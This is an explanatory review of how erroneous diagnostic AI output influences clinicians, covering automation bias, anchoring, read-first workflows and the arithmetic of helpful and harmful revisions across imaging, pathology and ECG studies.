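# Workflow and interface designs that limit the effect of wrong AI output on clinicians' diagnoses

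## How a wrong AI output changes a diagnosis

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes a medical image or a written account of a patient and returns a finding, a score or a suggested diagnosis. In most uses, a clinician sees that result and makes the decision. This combination often works well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews randomised trials of breast screening and colonoscopy in which clinicians with AI found more cancers and precancerous growths than clinicians without it.

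Clinicians who see a wrong AI result often follow it, even on cases they would have diagnosed correctly on their own. How often this happens depends partly on things other than the AI's accuracy, such as whether the result appears before or after the clinician has looked at the case. Hospitals and manufacturers can change those things without building a better AI.

### Reading an image with AI

Many of the experiments come from screening mammography, the routine X-ray examination of women with no known breast cancer. A radiologist looks at two views of each breast and decides whether anything looks suspicious enough to call the woman back for more tests. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that European guidelines recommend two radiologists for every examination, and that several countries struggle to find enough radiologists.

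Computer-aided detection (CAD) is a name for both older and newer software that marks suspicious regions on medical images. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested a commercial product that gives each breast a score from 0 to 100 and outlines any region that scores 10 or more. They used a score of 40 as the threshold above which the AI flags the whole examination. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. The radiologists saw the AI result while deciding, which is called concurrent reading. An interpretation without any AI result is called an unaided read.

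Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader clears. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues measured both in a reader study, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases whose true diagnoses the researchers know. Half of the 758 women had cancer. Without AI, the radiologists flagged 307 of the 379 women with cancer (81% sensitivity) and cleared 255 of the 379 without it (67% specificity). With AI, six weeks later, sensitivity fell to 75% and specificity rose to 86%.

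With AI, the radiologists' accuracy across all 758 women rose from about 74% to 80%, but they missed more cancers overall. They missed 39 cancers that they had caught before, and caught 16 that they had missed. Some of those changes are probably the ordinary inconsistency of people who read the same images twice, but the overall shift fits the AI's performance. Alone, the AI had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, and the readers moved toward both. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had taken its threshold from ordinary screening, where the prevalence of cancer (the share of cases in which it is present) is far below one half. In the Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists found cancer in about five or six women per thousand.

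### Two kinds of wrong output

A wrong AI output can report disease that is absent (a false positive) or miss disease that is present (a false negative). A false positive puts a mark on the screen that the clinician can inspect and dismiss, but when the AI misses a cancer, its output looks the same as it would for a healthy case.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme as they interpreted 60 cases, first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked less actively at those images, making slightly fewer fixations per second. On the 14 normal cases that the AI wrongly marked, however, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, shows one of these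 mammograms in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it without AI, but only two did with AI, which also marked it but gave scores of only 35 and 10. Perhaps a low score reassures a reader who was already worried. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the sizes of these changes would not carry over to a clinic.

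False alarms from AI can do harm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery, on 20 brain scans, half of which had at least one false-positive AI mark. At the falsely marked spots, the three least experienced readers rated an aneurysm "certainly not present" 19 times out of 30 without AI and 7 times out of 30 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI scan 9 times without AI and 21 times with it. The three most experienced readers gave the "certainly not present" rating 19 times out of 30 both with and without AI.

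Yet the inexperienced group also gained the most from the AI, with their sensitivity rising from 69% to 100%. Removing the software would have avoided a dozen unnecessary follow-up scans, but they would again have missed almost a third of the aneurysms.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias, one of two habits of mind that can lead a clinician to accept a wrong AI answer, is following an automated suggestion without enough independent checking. Conti and colleagues give the example of a radiologist in a busy screening session. The AI marks nothing on one mammogram, so she signs it off as negative after a quick glance and misses a small mass with spiky edges.

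Anchoring is the pull of a previously seen value or opinion on a person's judgement. In the paper's example, a radiologist notices some faint spiky edges on a lesion, but the AI has already given it a low malignancy score, and she reports it as probably benign. A biopsy later finds invasive cancer. Unlike in the first case, where the radiologist hardly checked the AI's output, she did check here, but the score she had already seen outweighed what she noticed.

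Experimenters cannot always tell automation bias from anchoring by the final answer alone, and they do not all use the terms in the same way. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The team secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the AI's advice came first, readers followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%), which the team counted as automation bias. When the advice came second, readers abandoned a correct first impression for the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%), which the team counted as anchoring. That label is loose, because the opinion that came first was the reader's own. A plainer name is harmful revision, which means changing a correct provisional decision to a wrong one after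 seeing the AI result. A helpful revision is a change from wrong to correct.

### How large the effect can be

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known measurement of this effect. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. The category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not itself a diagnosis, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, an article by the radiologists' society RSNA. The AI suggested the right category for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and the wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40. The years of experience below come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

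| Readers | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions are correct, the three groups rate mammograms with almost equal accuracy. When the suggestions are wrong, the most experienced group rates fewer than half of the mammograms correctly, and the least experienced group about one in five.

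The suggestions in this experiment did not come from a working AI. Sánchez points out that the radiologists only believed the advice came from a new product, that the error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' decisions did not affect patients. The table also compares mammograms with right suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, not reading with AI to reading without it. Good advice may therefore have raised the scores in the first column, as well as bad advice lowering those in the second. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level will follow bad advice, but it does not estimate how often they do so in ordinary screening.

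### What a designer can choose

Both Dratsch and a commentator on his study proposed changes to the set-up around the algorithm. Dratsch suggested to RSNA that the system could show how confident it is. Pascal Baltzer of the Medical University of Vienna, whose editorial AuntMinnie summarises, suggested among other things that the AI could run in the background and sort cases. A designer has at least five such choices:

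- When the result appears: as soon as the case opens, or only after the clinician has made a provisional decision.
- Who calls it up: the software automatically, or the clinician on request.
- What it contains: a bare category, a mark on the image, a score, a level of confidence, an explanation.
- Which cases get one: all of them, or only those where the AI is confident or has found something.
- Who decides: the clinician, the AI for some of the cases, or a further reader who settles disagreements.

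In the aneurysm experiment, Kim and colleagues told readers to study the AI's marks before the original images. The marks appeared automatically on every assisted scan, and the radiologist made the final decision. Changing any one of these design choices could have produced different results with the same software and the same nine readers.

### Counting helpful and harmful revisions

To compare designs, one has to count what each does when the AI is right as well as when it is wrong. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the sum is:

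**Net change in accuracy = P(reader wrong, AI right) × helpful revision rate − P(reader right, AI wrong) × harmful revision rate**

P is the share of all cases that fall into each group. The helpful revision rate is the share of the first group in which the reader switches to the AI's correct answer, and the harmful revision rate is the share of the second group in which the reader switches to the AI's wrong answer. Cases where the reader and the AI agree are left out, on the assumption that people rarely abandon an answer the AI has just confirmed. In concurrent reading, the reader makes no provisional decision, so researchers have to estimate the same quantities from unaided reads of the same cases.

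Suppose a reader is right on 85% of cases and an AI on 90%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 cases, the reader is wrong and the AI right on 135 (0.15 × 0.90), and the reader is right and the AI wrong on 85 (0.85 × 0.10). If the reader accepts the AI's correct answer in 40% of the first group, 54 diagnoses are corrected. If the reader accepts its wrong answer in 30% of the second, 25.5 diagnoses become wrong. The net gain of 28.5 cases raises the reader's accuracy to about 87.9%, which is still below the AI's 90%.

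A design that makes the reader warier of the AI in general and halves both rates would prevent half of the harmful revisions, but it would also reduce the accuracy gain to 1.4 points. A stricter design might cut the harmful rate from 30% to 10% and the helpful rate from 40% to 15%. Reporting only the drop in the harmful rate would make this design look very successful, even though the accuracy gain would have shrunk to 1.2 points. In this example, each point off the helpful rate lowers accuracy about 1.6 times as much as a point off the harmful rate raises it, because the AI corrects the reader more often than it contradicts a correct answer.

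A hospital may still prefer the stricter design, because a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall count equally toward accuracy, though few patients would consider them equally bad. Doing the calculation separately for people with the disease and people without it gives the change in sensitivity for the first group and the change in specificity for the second.

Measured rates can be much lower than the ones in the example. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists judge 24 skin lesions each, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong on five. The dermatologists switched to the AI's correct answer in 139 of the 1,384 decisions where they had first been wrong and the AI was right. They switched to its wrong answer in 82 of the 569 decisions where they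 had first been right and the AI was wrong. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point. It would have risen by about 26 points if they had accepted all the correct advice and rejected all the wrong advice. The researchers counted ratings near the middle of the scale as errors, so some of the "wrong" first answers were only undecided.

| | Reader wrong, AI right | Reader right, AI wrong | Helpful revision rate | Harmful revision rate | Net change |
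|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 13.5% | 8.5% | 40% | 30% | +2.9 points |
| Both rates halved | 13.5% | 8.5% | 20% | 15% | +1.4 points |
| Stricter design | 13.5% | 8.5% | 15% | 10% | +1.2 points |
| Küper and colleagues | 25.9% | 10.6% | 10% | 14% | +1.1 points |

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reluctance to accept advice across ten datasets, four of them medical. People accepted correct advice that contradicted them 34% of the time, and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 80% of the time. Groups like these lose more by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice.

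### When reader and AI err on the same cases

Human and AI errors are probably not independent, because some cases, such as a faint tumour, are hard for both. In the dermatology experiment, the reader and the AI were both wrong in about 10% of decisions, where independent errors would have given about 7.5%. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where the AI disagreed with one person working without it, and checked the answer of a second person who also worked without it. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong. If human and AI errors were independent, those two figures should be about the same.

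If the reader and the AI in the worked example keep their accuracies of 85% and 90% but are both wrong on 60 cases in 1,000 instead of 15, the AI can correct the reader on only 90 cases and mislead the reader on only 40. At the old revision rates, the gain is 2.4 points, a modest drop because the AI has fewer chances to harm as well as fewer chances to help. The maximum possible gain, which a reader who could always tell good advice from bad would achieve, falls further, from 13.5 points to 9.

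The revision rates may not stay constant, however. If a radiologist and an AI both respond to the same ambiguous shadow, the radiologist may treat the AI's output as new evidence and so count the shadow twice. Economists call this correlation neglect, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) contains a model in which it can make a person do worse with AI assistance than without it. In a related model, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a more capable AI can even lower accuracy when its evidence overlaps heavily with the person's, because the person then has more evidence to count twice. Lowering the person's trust in the AI makes that outcome rarer, but it also creates more situations in which the AI would do better alone. These are mathematical results about idealised decision-makers, and it is an open question how closely radiologists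 resemble them.

Shared errors also limit any design that relies on disagreement between the reader and the AI to prompt a second look. In the revised example, both give the same wrong answer in 60 of every 1,000 cases, and nothing on the screen gives the reader a reason to reconsider.

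## Reading first, then seeing the AI result

In a read-first workflow, the clinician makes a provisional decision, then sees the AI result and may revise. Events on the screen follow this order:

1. The clinician opens the case while the software hides the AI's marks, scores and categories.
2. The clinician examines the images and enters a provisional decision.
3. The software reveals the AI result, automatically or at the click of a button.
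4. The clinician compares the two answers, looks again where they differ, and keeps or changes the provisional decision.
5. The clinician signs the final decision.

### The argument for deciding first

The argument for reading first has two premises. The first is that an early AI result shapes where a clinician looks and how she interprets what she sees. The second is that a clinician who has already committed to an answer is harder to sway. If both are true, wrong advice does less harm when it arrives after the clinician has made her own decision.

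The workflow could be a poor choice even if both premises are true. Clinicians who have committed to a wrong answer are also harder to sway, so correct AI advice helps them less.

### How an early result shapes search and judgement

Eye tracking gives the most direct evidence about search. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) reports that the ten British screening readers looked less actively at cancers that the AI had missed. Their eyes rested on 0.44 spots per second instead of 0.47. Taib and colleagues found that each pause of the eye was slightly shorter on normal mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Correct AI output did not change the readers' eye movements.

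A 6% drop in the rate of looking seems too small to explain the 32-point fall in sensitivity on those cancers, so some readers probably looked at the tumour and, with no mark on the screen, decided it was harmless. Reading first keeps the AI out of the initial search, but the reader still has the AI result in view when judging doubtful areas again in step 4.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured the pull on judgement. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. They then modelled the later answer as a weighted average:

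**Final estimate = (1 − w) × unaided estimate + w × AI estimate**

A weight w of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means that she copied it. The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own. For example, if an expert first estimates that a sample has 20% tumour cells and the AI estimates 40%, equal weights give a final answer of 30%. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so if 20% was correct, she would approve a sample that may give a falsely negative genetic test.

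Giving AI estimates a large weight is not necessarily a bias, since averaging two independent estimates is often sensible. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice. The harm lies in cases where the expert was on the right side of the 25% line when working alone but ended up on the wrong side, along with the AI, after seeing its estimate. These cases made up about 7% of all AI-assisted estimates. The total includes estimates where the AI was right, so the 7% is not a harmful revision rate. On the same basis, the dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues made harmful revisions in only 1.5% of decisions, but the pathology AI made substantial errors on roughly half of the images.

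The pathology experts assessed half of the images under time pressure. This did not make these losses more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the true values, and the experts gave the AI's estimates more weight. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. This was not a test of a read-first workflow, because the AI's estimate was already on the screen when the experts formed their second judgement. But the results suggest that people who are confident in their own answer are somewhat more resistant to advice, and that time pressure weakens this resistance.

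### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. The AI gave every finding a confidence score and used a red triangle to flag those that scored 60% or more.

Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags as soon as the X-ray opened. The other eight answered all 33 questions before clicking a button to reveal the AI's answers, and could then revise their own. A finding counted as truly present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the image earlier marked it. The researchers favoured images on which those radiologists had disagreed.

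| | AI visible from the start | Radiologist decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings marked present | 71% | 65% |
| AI-flagged critical findings marked present | 67% | 65% |
| AI-flagged non-critical findings marked present | 76% | 65% |
| Jump in acceptance at the flag threshold | 24 points | 11 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
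| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Images on which participants found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The radiologists who saw the AI result at once agreed with it more. The best evidence that the flags caused this is that their chance of marking a finding as present jumped by 24 percentage points at an AI score of 60%, the threshold for flagging a finding with a triangle on the screen. Scores of 59% and 61% mean almost the same thing about an X-ray, so the chance would have risen smoothly through 60% if the radiologists had ignored the triangles.

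It also jumped by 11 points among the radiologists who decided first, even though they had given nearly all of their final answers before any triangle appeared. Some of that jump probably reflects differences between the findings above and below the threshold, so the flags' effect on the other group may be closer to 13 points than to 24.

Almost all of the extra agreement was on findings that do not need immediate medical care. On critical findings, the two groups accepted flags at nearly the same rate. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into diagnosing critical findings and paid less attention to the flags. They thought of this analysis only after seeing the main results, so it is more a hypothesis for further experiments to test than a result.

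The accuracy figures are weak evidence for reading first. Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI result did four points better when the AI was wrong, but the standard errors are two points for one group and four for the other, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The figures also cover only the findings on which the team expected radiologists to disagree least. On those findings, the two groups accepted the AI's flags at virtually the same rate, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to the order of reading.

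The experiment was small for what it set out to detect. Before analysing the data, the team estimated that the experiment had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI, and set a lenient significance threshold of p = 0.1. Participants saw one image per dog with no medical history, and they knew that their answers would not affect any animal's treatment.

The experiment gives much clearer evidence that radiologists tend to keep their first answers. Those who had decided before seeing the AI's answers changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers afterward, or about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed. In 47 of those changes, they added a finding that the AI had flagged. They often spent very little time on the AI's output.

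The radiologists who decided first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion on critical findings that they had marked and the AI had not flagged. They said they would want one 9% of the time, compared with 22% for those who saw the AI result at once. They also rated the AI's effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group, although they spent no longer on the images.

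### Correct answers that readers gave up

By contrast, Filippo Pesapane's mammography experiment, published in *European Radiology* in 2026, suggests at face value that deciding first gives almost no protection. Readers switched from a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases (61 of 180), almost as often as they followed wrong advice shown before they answered (36.1%).

However, the two percentages do not measure the same thing. Six readers each saw 60 mammograms with altered advice, for a total of 360 readings, which matches the two groups of 180 that AuntMinnieEurope reports. Both percentages therefore seem to cover every altered case, whatever the reader would have concluded without the advice.

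Readers who saw the AI's advice first counted as following it even if they would have chosen the wrong category on their own. When the advice came second, readers counted only if they started with the right category and then abandoned it. Those who started with the same wrong category as the AI and kept it did not count, although their final answers were also wrong. Including them would raise the 33.9%, perhaps above the 36.1%.

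The harmful revision rate is also higher if we count only the cases where the reader's first answer was right. If first answers were right in, say, 85% of the altered cases, readers gave up 61 of 153 correct answers, a rate of 40%.

Neither adjustment strengthens the case for reading first. Reading first may still have a modest benefit, because with 180 cases in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of five points in either direction, and a larger one when the same six people supply all the readings. Wrong advice was also far more frequent than in a clinic, and half of the mammograms showed cancer. AuntMinnieEurope lists an initial unaided read among the safeguards that a safer workflow may require, but the experiment's results give that recommendation little support.

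Heatmaps made a much bigger difference than order did. In the last of three reading sessions, the radiologists also saw heatmaps, which coloured the areas that had most influenced the AI's output. With these maps, they followed wrong advice in 32 of 180 cases (17.8%) when it came first, and gave up a correct answer in 31 of 180 (17.2%). Among the least experienced readers, the rate of following wrong advice fell from 41.7% to 20.0%.

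Heatmaps might not do as well in practice. By the last session, the readers had already interpreted the same mammograms twice, though with at least a month between sessions. The errors were also artificial, because the team created them by shifting the AI's category. If the heatmap still came from the unaltered AI, it gave readers valid evidence against the false category. When an AI is actually wrong, its heatmap would reflect the same error.

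### Why some readers revise and others do not

The veterinary radiologists changed 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. The dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues, who also answered first, gave up 14% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. Pesapane's readers gave up at least a third of theirs. No experiment has isolated the cause of this variation, but differences in set-up probably contribute.

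One difference is the amount of work needed to reconsider a reading. The veterinary radiologists had 33 answers per image, and the AI disagreed with about four of them, so taking the AI seriously meant going back over several answers in an examination they had just finished. A mammogram reader in Pesapane's experiment had only one category to reconsider. Fogliato and colleagues compare the effect of revisiting answers to that of an interruption, and cite research in which people who reverse a decision feel more regret afterwards, even when the reversal improves the outcome.

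The studies also differed in how much readers had to change their answers to agree with the AI. Moving a mammogram up or down by one BI-RADS category is a small change, and Pesapane's team chose it because it was plausible. Changing a finding from "absent" to "present" is a complete reversal. Users of the veterinary AI also had reason to doubt it, since only 52% of its flags were correct by the majority vote. Some participants complained of searching for things they eventually decided were not there.

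Readers' certainty about their first rating may matter most in whether they change it after seeing the AI result. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked ten radiology residents in Romania to rate 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later, the residents saw the same images again, with their earlier ratings and the output of a commercial AI. They changed 216 of 2,230 ratings (9.7%), including 27% of those they had first made with a confidence of 2 out of 5 and 3.6% of those made with a confidence of 5.

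Writing an answer down does not by itself commit a reader to it. A reader who enters "probably benign" because the form requires an answer has little conviction to help her resist the AI. In these doubtful cases, the AI's advice could help most if it is right and do the most damage if it is wrong.

The residents also had to choose a reason for every change. For 79 of the 216 changed ratings, they said the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked. For 70, about a third, they said they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. The reason for the remaining 67 was something else or unclear. Unlike a resident who finds an overlooked mass, one who defers to the AI may not have checked its output against the image.

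Trust played a larger part when the residents kept their rating and changed only their confidence in it. They gave trust in the AI as the reason in 271 of 325 such cases. Across all readings, confidence rose 372 times and fell 57 times. Reading first does not prevent this influence, which is dangerous when the resident and the AI make the same error, because the resident becomes surer of a wrong answer and less likely to ask a colleague. Cîrlig and colleagues had no group that reread the images without AI, so some of the changes in ratings and confidence would probably have happened anyway.

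### Which order produces more correct answers

Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing for making people think before they receive help, an idea that originated outside radiology. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested it on members of the public in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Fogliato and colleagues report that participants relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide first. Having to decide first also lowered their trust in the AI and their willingness to work with it.

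Other experiments with lay people found smaller effects. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) found that people were slightly more accurate overall when they made a prediction before seeing the AI's. Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton (2021) found no difference between predicting first and seeing the AI's prediction first. Professionals may behave differently because they have settled habits and more knowledge to help them question the advice.

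Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, ran two experiments and found an advantage in both for showing doctors the AI result before they decided. In one, 12 radiologists looked for injuries on 240 knee MRI scans with a simulated AI that was right on 80% of them. They decided before seeing the AI result on half the scans and after seeing it on the other half. In the other experiment, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with a simulated AI that was right on 70%; 21 decided first and 23 saw the AI result first. The researchers also tested heatmaps for the MRI scans and written comments for the ECGs as explanations.

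| Accuracy | No AI | Doctor first | Doctor first, with explanation | AI first | AI first, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI, less experienced | 77% | 84% | 73% | 81% | 83% |
| MRI, more experienced | 81% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| ECG, novices | 45% | 63% | 67% | 83% | 82% |
| ECG, experts | 66% | 68% | 69% | 82% | 82% |

In the MRI experiment, the advantage of showing the AI result first comes entirely from the scans with heatmaps. Without heatmaps, radiologists did as well or slightly better when they decided before seeing the AI result. When less experienced radiologists decided first, their accuracy was 84% without heatmaps and 73% with them, which is below their unaided level. This is the opposite of Pesapane's result, even though both teams made their heatmaps with the same technique. The differences between individual MRI set-ups were not statistically significant,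 so the heatmaps may have reduced accuracy by less than the table shows. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on heatmaps to improve a read-first workflow.

The ECG result is far larger and harder to explain. The AI was right on 70% of the recordings. Even if the doctors who saw its result first accepted every correct suggestion, they would have had to be right on 40% of the recordings where the AI was wrong to reach 82%. Doctors rarely tell correct suggestions from wrong ones that well. These doctors never read the ECGs unaided, so they may have been better readers than the others, although the researchers assigned participants at random and matched the groups for expertise.

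Cabitza and colleagues suggest that doctors who decide first become attached to their answer and dismiss the AI even when it is right. The behaviour of the veterinary radiologists fits this explanation. But the researchers did not compare the two orders separately for right and wrong advice, so their experiments cannot confirm the explanation or show whether deciding first reduced the harm from the AI's errors, which is the central claim in the argument for reading first.

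### The good advice that readers discard

The main objection to reading first is that it reduces the influence of correct AI advice as well as wrong advice. The veterinary experiment makes it possible to estimate how often radiologists who decided first rejected correct advice. The AI was right on 94% of all findings and these radiologists on 90%, and their final answers differed from the AI's on 11%. Each answer is either "present" or "absent", so whenever two answers differ, exactly one is right. The AI alone was therefore right on about 7.5% of findings and the radiologist alone on about 3.5%, which means that when they disagreed with the AI, the radiologists were wrong about twice as often as they were right.

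The accuracy figures for right and wrong advice give a similar result. Deciding first raised accuracy by four percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The veterinary AI was wrong on about 6% of findings, so in every 1,000 findings, deciding first would prevent about two errors on the 60 where the AI was wrong and add about 19 on the 940 where it was right. These estimates are rough because the accuracy figures have standard errors of one to four points.

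The extra errors in this experiment were false alarms. When the AI was right, the radiologists who decided first wrongly marked 6% of absent findings as present, compared with 4% in the other group, but they missed 8% of the findings that were present, compared with 11%. That trade-off might be acceptable in a screening programme where missed cancers matter more than unnecessary recalls. However, the difference in missed findings is small enough to be due to chance, so a larger experiment would need to confirm it before anyone relied on it.

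Readers who decide first can still benefit from good advice. Of the 216 ratings that the Romanian residents changed, 131 moved closer to the consensus of two experts and 80 moved further away. The share of suspicious breasts (BI-RADS 4 or 5 according to the experts) that the residents also rated as suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, with no increase in false alarms among the other breasts. Residents with a few months' experience of breast imaging have more to learn from an AI than specialists do, and they may be aware of this.

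Other studies found worse results. When the dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer only 10% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues report that just under half of the changes doctors made after seeing the AI were mistakes. That figure is hard to reconcile with the ECG novices' rise from 45% to 63%, which would require a much higher ratio of good changes to bad ones.

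The case for reading first is therefore strongest when the AI is not much better than its users, or when its accuracy is in doubt, such as after a software update or a change of scanner. The workflow also depends on a careful first read, but a clinician who knows that an AI will check her work may search less thoroughly. If the AI is reliable and the readers are hurried or inexperienced, reading first may leave more errors in place than it prevents.

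Fogliato and colleagues propose a compromise that they did not test. The AI's answers would stay visible from the start, but a radiologist who disagreed with a confident AI answer on a critical finding would have to write down why or get a second radiologist's opinion. Fewer radiologists would then ignore good advice out of attachment to their first answer. However, the rule would also favor agreeing with the AI, even when it is confidently wrong, because only disagreement would take extra effort.

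## Keeping the first read thorough and on record

Hiding the AI result until the clinician has answered keeps it from influencing her first decision. That decision may still be worse than one she would make without AI, because she may search less carefully if she knows that software will mark the suspicious areas afterwards. And if nothing records her first decision, she can drop it without anyone noticing.

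### Reduced first search

In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested for what they called a safety-net effect, in which people search less when they expect help. "Reduced first search" is a clearer name, because "safety-net review" refers to a workflow in which the AI checks decisions that clinicians have already made.

The team recruited 52 people with no expertise in reading mammograms to search computer-generated images for clusters of microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of breast cancer. Each person searched 100 images without CAD and 100 with it. With CAD, they first searched alone, and then the software marked suspicious regions. The team tracked the eye movements of 48 participants.

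Observers looked at significantly less of the image before the marks appeared than they did when no marks were coming. With 48 observers, the t-statistic of 5.48 implies an average drop of about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the individual differences (5.48 / √48). If those differences were normally distributed, roughly four in five observers looked at less of the image when they expected marks.

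This did not measurably harm detection. With CAD, observers found more of the clusters it marked than they did without it, and about as many of the unmarked ones. But the test on unmarked clusters was probably weak. In a later experiment with the same set-up, only 4 of the 40 clusters were unmarked, and with so few per observer, a drop of several percentage points could go unnoticed. Observers also searched each image again after the marks appeared, which may have made up for a careless first search.

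*Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) describes the later experiment, in which CAD showed a mark only when the observer clicked on a suspicious spot. Coverage did not fall with CAD; it was 66.0%, compared with 65.1% without. Perhaps observers had less reason to relax, since the software could not mark anything in an area where they never clicked.

A less thorough first search can also make an AI look more useful than it is. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers without AI, but only 75 in her first read when she knows an AI will follow. The AI then marks 20 of the 25 she missed, and she accepts every mark, for a total of 95. Comparing her first and final answers credits the AI with 20 extra cancers, but she finds only 15 more than she would have alone. Du-Crow and colleagues urge researchers to allow for this when they estimate the benefit of CAD. The same caution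 applies to helpful revision rates, unless the first answers come from a separate session without AI.

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, argues that reading first works well despite this concern. She had 20 untrained observers judge 1,000 mammograms, a tenth of them with a cancer, in each of two conditions. In one condition, any CAD mark appeared with the mammogram. In the other, observers answered, then saw any mark, and answered again. They missed 21% of the cancers when they answered first and 29% when the marks came with the image, and false alarms did not differ significantly.

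Both conditions included CAD, so the comparison cannot show whether the first search was as thorough as a search without it. The advantage of answering first is also doubtful, because it came mainly from images where the mark was on healthy tissue and the cancer was elsewhere. Observers answered only "present" or "absent", so someone who missed the cancer but switched to "present" because of the misplaced mark counted as having found it. Kunar acknowledges this ambiguity and suggests having future observers click on the cancer. When the mark was in the right place, those who answered first missed more cancers (11% against 6%). They also spent only about 1.3 seconds on the first answer and half a second on the second, so their search is hardly comparable to a radiologist's.

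Radiologists search images differently when they have AI, though this is not always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer, with and without a commercial AI. Overall, they distinguished cancers from healthy cases better with the AI. According to *Sharper screening: AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, their eyes covered less of the breast with AI (9.5% against 11.1%), but they spent longer on the lesions themselves (5.4 seconds against 4.4). They tended to look over more of the breast before switching on the AI's marks, and then concentrated on the marked regions. If the AI misses a cancer, a radiologist who skips that part of the image can miss it too.

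### Locked, logged and mental first reads

A designer also has to decide what happens to the first answer once the AI result appears. If the first read is locked, the reader cannot change it, and another person or a fixed rule has to settle any disagreement with the AI. If it is logged, the software stores the answer and the time, but the reader may still enter a different final answer. If it is only mental, the reader forms an opinion from the images before opening the AI result, and nothing is recorded.

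| First read | Harmful revisions | Helpful revisions | What a hospital can check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Impossible for the same reader | Impossible for the same reader | The first answer and how the disagreement ended |
| Logged | Possible and visible | Possible and visible | Both answers and the time between them |
| Mental | Possible and invisible | Possible and invisible | Only the final answer |

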